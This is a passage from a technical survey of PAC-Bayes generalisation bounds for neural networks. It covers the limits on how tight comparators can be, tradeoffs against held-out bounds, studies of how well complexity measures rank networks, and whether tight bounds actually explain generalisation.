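Foong and colleagues asked how tight a PAC-Bayes bound could be if one optimised everything at once. They proved that no comparator can do much better than the binary kl. The proof uses the fact that a convex function is the upper envelope of straight lines. For each line, the binomial distribution determines the smallest penalty that the bound must include. A comparator whose penalty is A can therefore be no larger than the binary kl plus A. A appears on both sides of the bound and cancels, leaving at best the kl bound without its 2√n factor.

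When the posterior equals the prior, this best case is the kl version of the held-out bound, which is looser than the exact binomial version. The difference is tiny for MNIST but not for small datasets. With one error on 18 held-out examples, at 90% confidence, the exact bound is 20.0%, the kl version is 24.4%, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 34.7%. No other comparator can bring the PAC-Bayes bound below 24.4%.

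A held-out bound also has a disadvantage, because setting aside 18 of 30 examples leaves only 12 for training. To find out which disadvantage is worse, Foong and colleagues generated two-class problems with a single input number and either 30 or 60 examples. They used 80,000 of these problems to train networks that take in a dataset and output a prior and a posterior, with the aim of minimising the average bound. In one version they also learnt the comparator. They trained separate networks for held-out bounds, varied the share of data used for the prior or for training from 0 to 80%, and compared the results on 1,024 new problems.

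With 40% of the data used for the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than every kl held-out bound. The exact held-out bound, with 40% of the data used for training, was the tightest of all, but its classifier had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier at the same split because it had learnt from fewer examples. Choosing the method with the tightest bound would therefore give the worse classifier.

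The learnt comparator gave almost the same results as Catoni's bound and the theoretical limit, so a better comparator would not have helped. PAC-Bayes would probably need a different proof technique to beat the exact held-out bound. The small differences may not carry over to realistic data, because these problems are very simple and Foong and colleagues did not correct for choosing the best split.

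### Do loose bounds rank networks correctly?

A bound far above the test error could still help someone choose between networks if it was lower for networks with lower test error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 *complexity measures*, quantities that are supposed to rise with the difference between test and training error. Many are the main terms of bounds, without the constants needed for a certificate.

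Their main experiment used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They trained the networks to about the same low training loss, so that a measure could not succeed just by reflecting the training error. They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column averages the correlation over groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

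| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on each layer's largest stretching factor | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm (products of weights along each path) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity to the worst change in the weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
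| Correct answer with a little random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The PAC-Bayes measure compares the size of the weights with how much noise can be added to them before the training error exceeds 10%. Its correlation of 0.29 means it ranks about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The bound based on stretching factors ranks only about 23% of pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would predict better than any other measure in the table.

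Averages like these can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It compared two training set-ups at a time that differed in one setting, with ten networks for each, and discarded comparisons in which the difference in error was too small to measure reliably. Every measure had at least one change of setting for which it always predicted the change in error in the wrong direction.

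Requiring a measure to work for every change is a severe test. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The effects of changing depth or width were much harder to predict, though some PAC-Bayes measures predicted many of them correctly. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons had differences large enough to use, so the evidence on width is limited. *Position* (2025) also argued that many measures of this kind are fragile.

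Neither study tested full certificates, but the earlier tables allow a small check of whether certificates rank networks by test error. Dziugaite and Roy's six networks trained on true labels form 13 pairs in which the randomised networks' test errors differ. The certificates rank six of these pairs correctly, about as many as guessing would. The test errors all lie within 0.3 points, so no method could have ranked them reliably. The six CIFAR-10 certificates with learnt priors that the earlier table compared with held-out bounds rank all six networks correctly. Those networks' test errors range from 14.8% to 25.4%, and their certificates consist almost entirely of errors on images not used to train the prior.

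### A small gap, a correct ranking and an explanation

A bound that always equaled three times the test error would rank networks perfectly by test error, despite its large gap. A held-out bound has a small gap and usually ranks networks well, but it only measures the error of a network that already exists. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that an explanation should predict how the error changes across a range of conditions, using as few details of the particular network as possible.

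A bound may match the measured error without explaining it, as a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin illustrates. If there are far more examples than weights, the number of weights is enough to explain the classifier's low error. If the error stays low as the number of weights grows, a better explanation is that the data allow a wide margin. A bound based on the size of the learnt weights may also match the measured error well. But doubling all the weights after training raises that bound without changing any predictions, so the size of the weights does not cause the low error.

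In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) consider bounds that use only the posterior's average training error and its divergence from the prior, including the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. They show that the best possible bound of this kind depends only on how much prior probability falls at each level of training error. This is because evening out a posterior's density, relative to the prior, among all networks with the same training error leaves the average training error unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. Two architectures with the same distribution of training errors under their priors would therefore have the same best bound, even if one generalised much better.

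The prior's average error is a poor guide to this bound. In an example with 500 training examples, a prior divides its probability equally between a classifier with no training errors and one with an error of 50%. The best bound with this prior is 6.2%, compared with 15.5% for a prior that puts all its probability on a classifier with an error of 10%. The prior must give good classifiers enough probability, but for large datasets that probability can be extremely small. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.025, a posterior on networks with no training errors can reach a certificate of 5% only if the prior gives such networks a probability of at least about e⁻³⁰⁷⁰. For a certificate of 1%, the probability must be at least about e⁻⁵⁹³.

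Picard-Weibel and colleagues also raise the earlier objection that a tight bound with a learnt prior doesn't explain why the prior was good. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) similarly argues that PAC-Bayes bounds become meaningful at practical scale once researchers optimise the prior along the training path, but that the result then depends on that path again.

Looser bounds with data-free priors can be more informative about why networks generalise. The training error and divergence of Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network imply that their prior gave a probability of at least e⁻⁶⁹⁰⁰ to networks that misclassify at most 11.2% of the training images. For labels chosen by coin flips, the corresponding probability is at most about e⁻¹⁸⁸⁰⁰ on average, whatever the prior. Networks near the random starting weights are therefore far more likely to fit the real labels than coin-flip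 labels. The certificate of 16.1% reflects this match between the architecture and the digits, but the bound cannot explain why the match exists.
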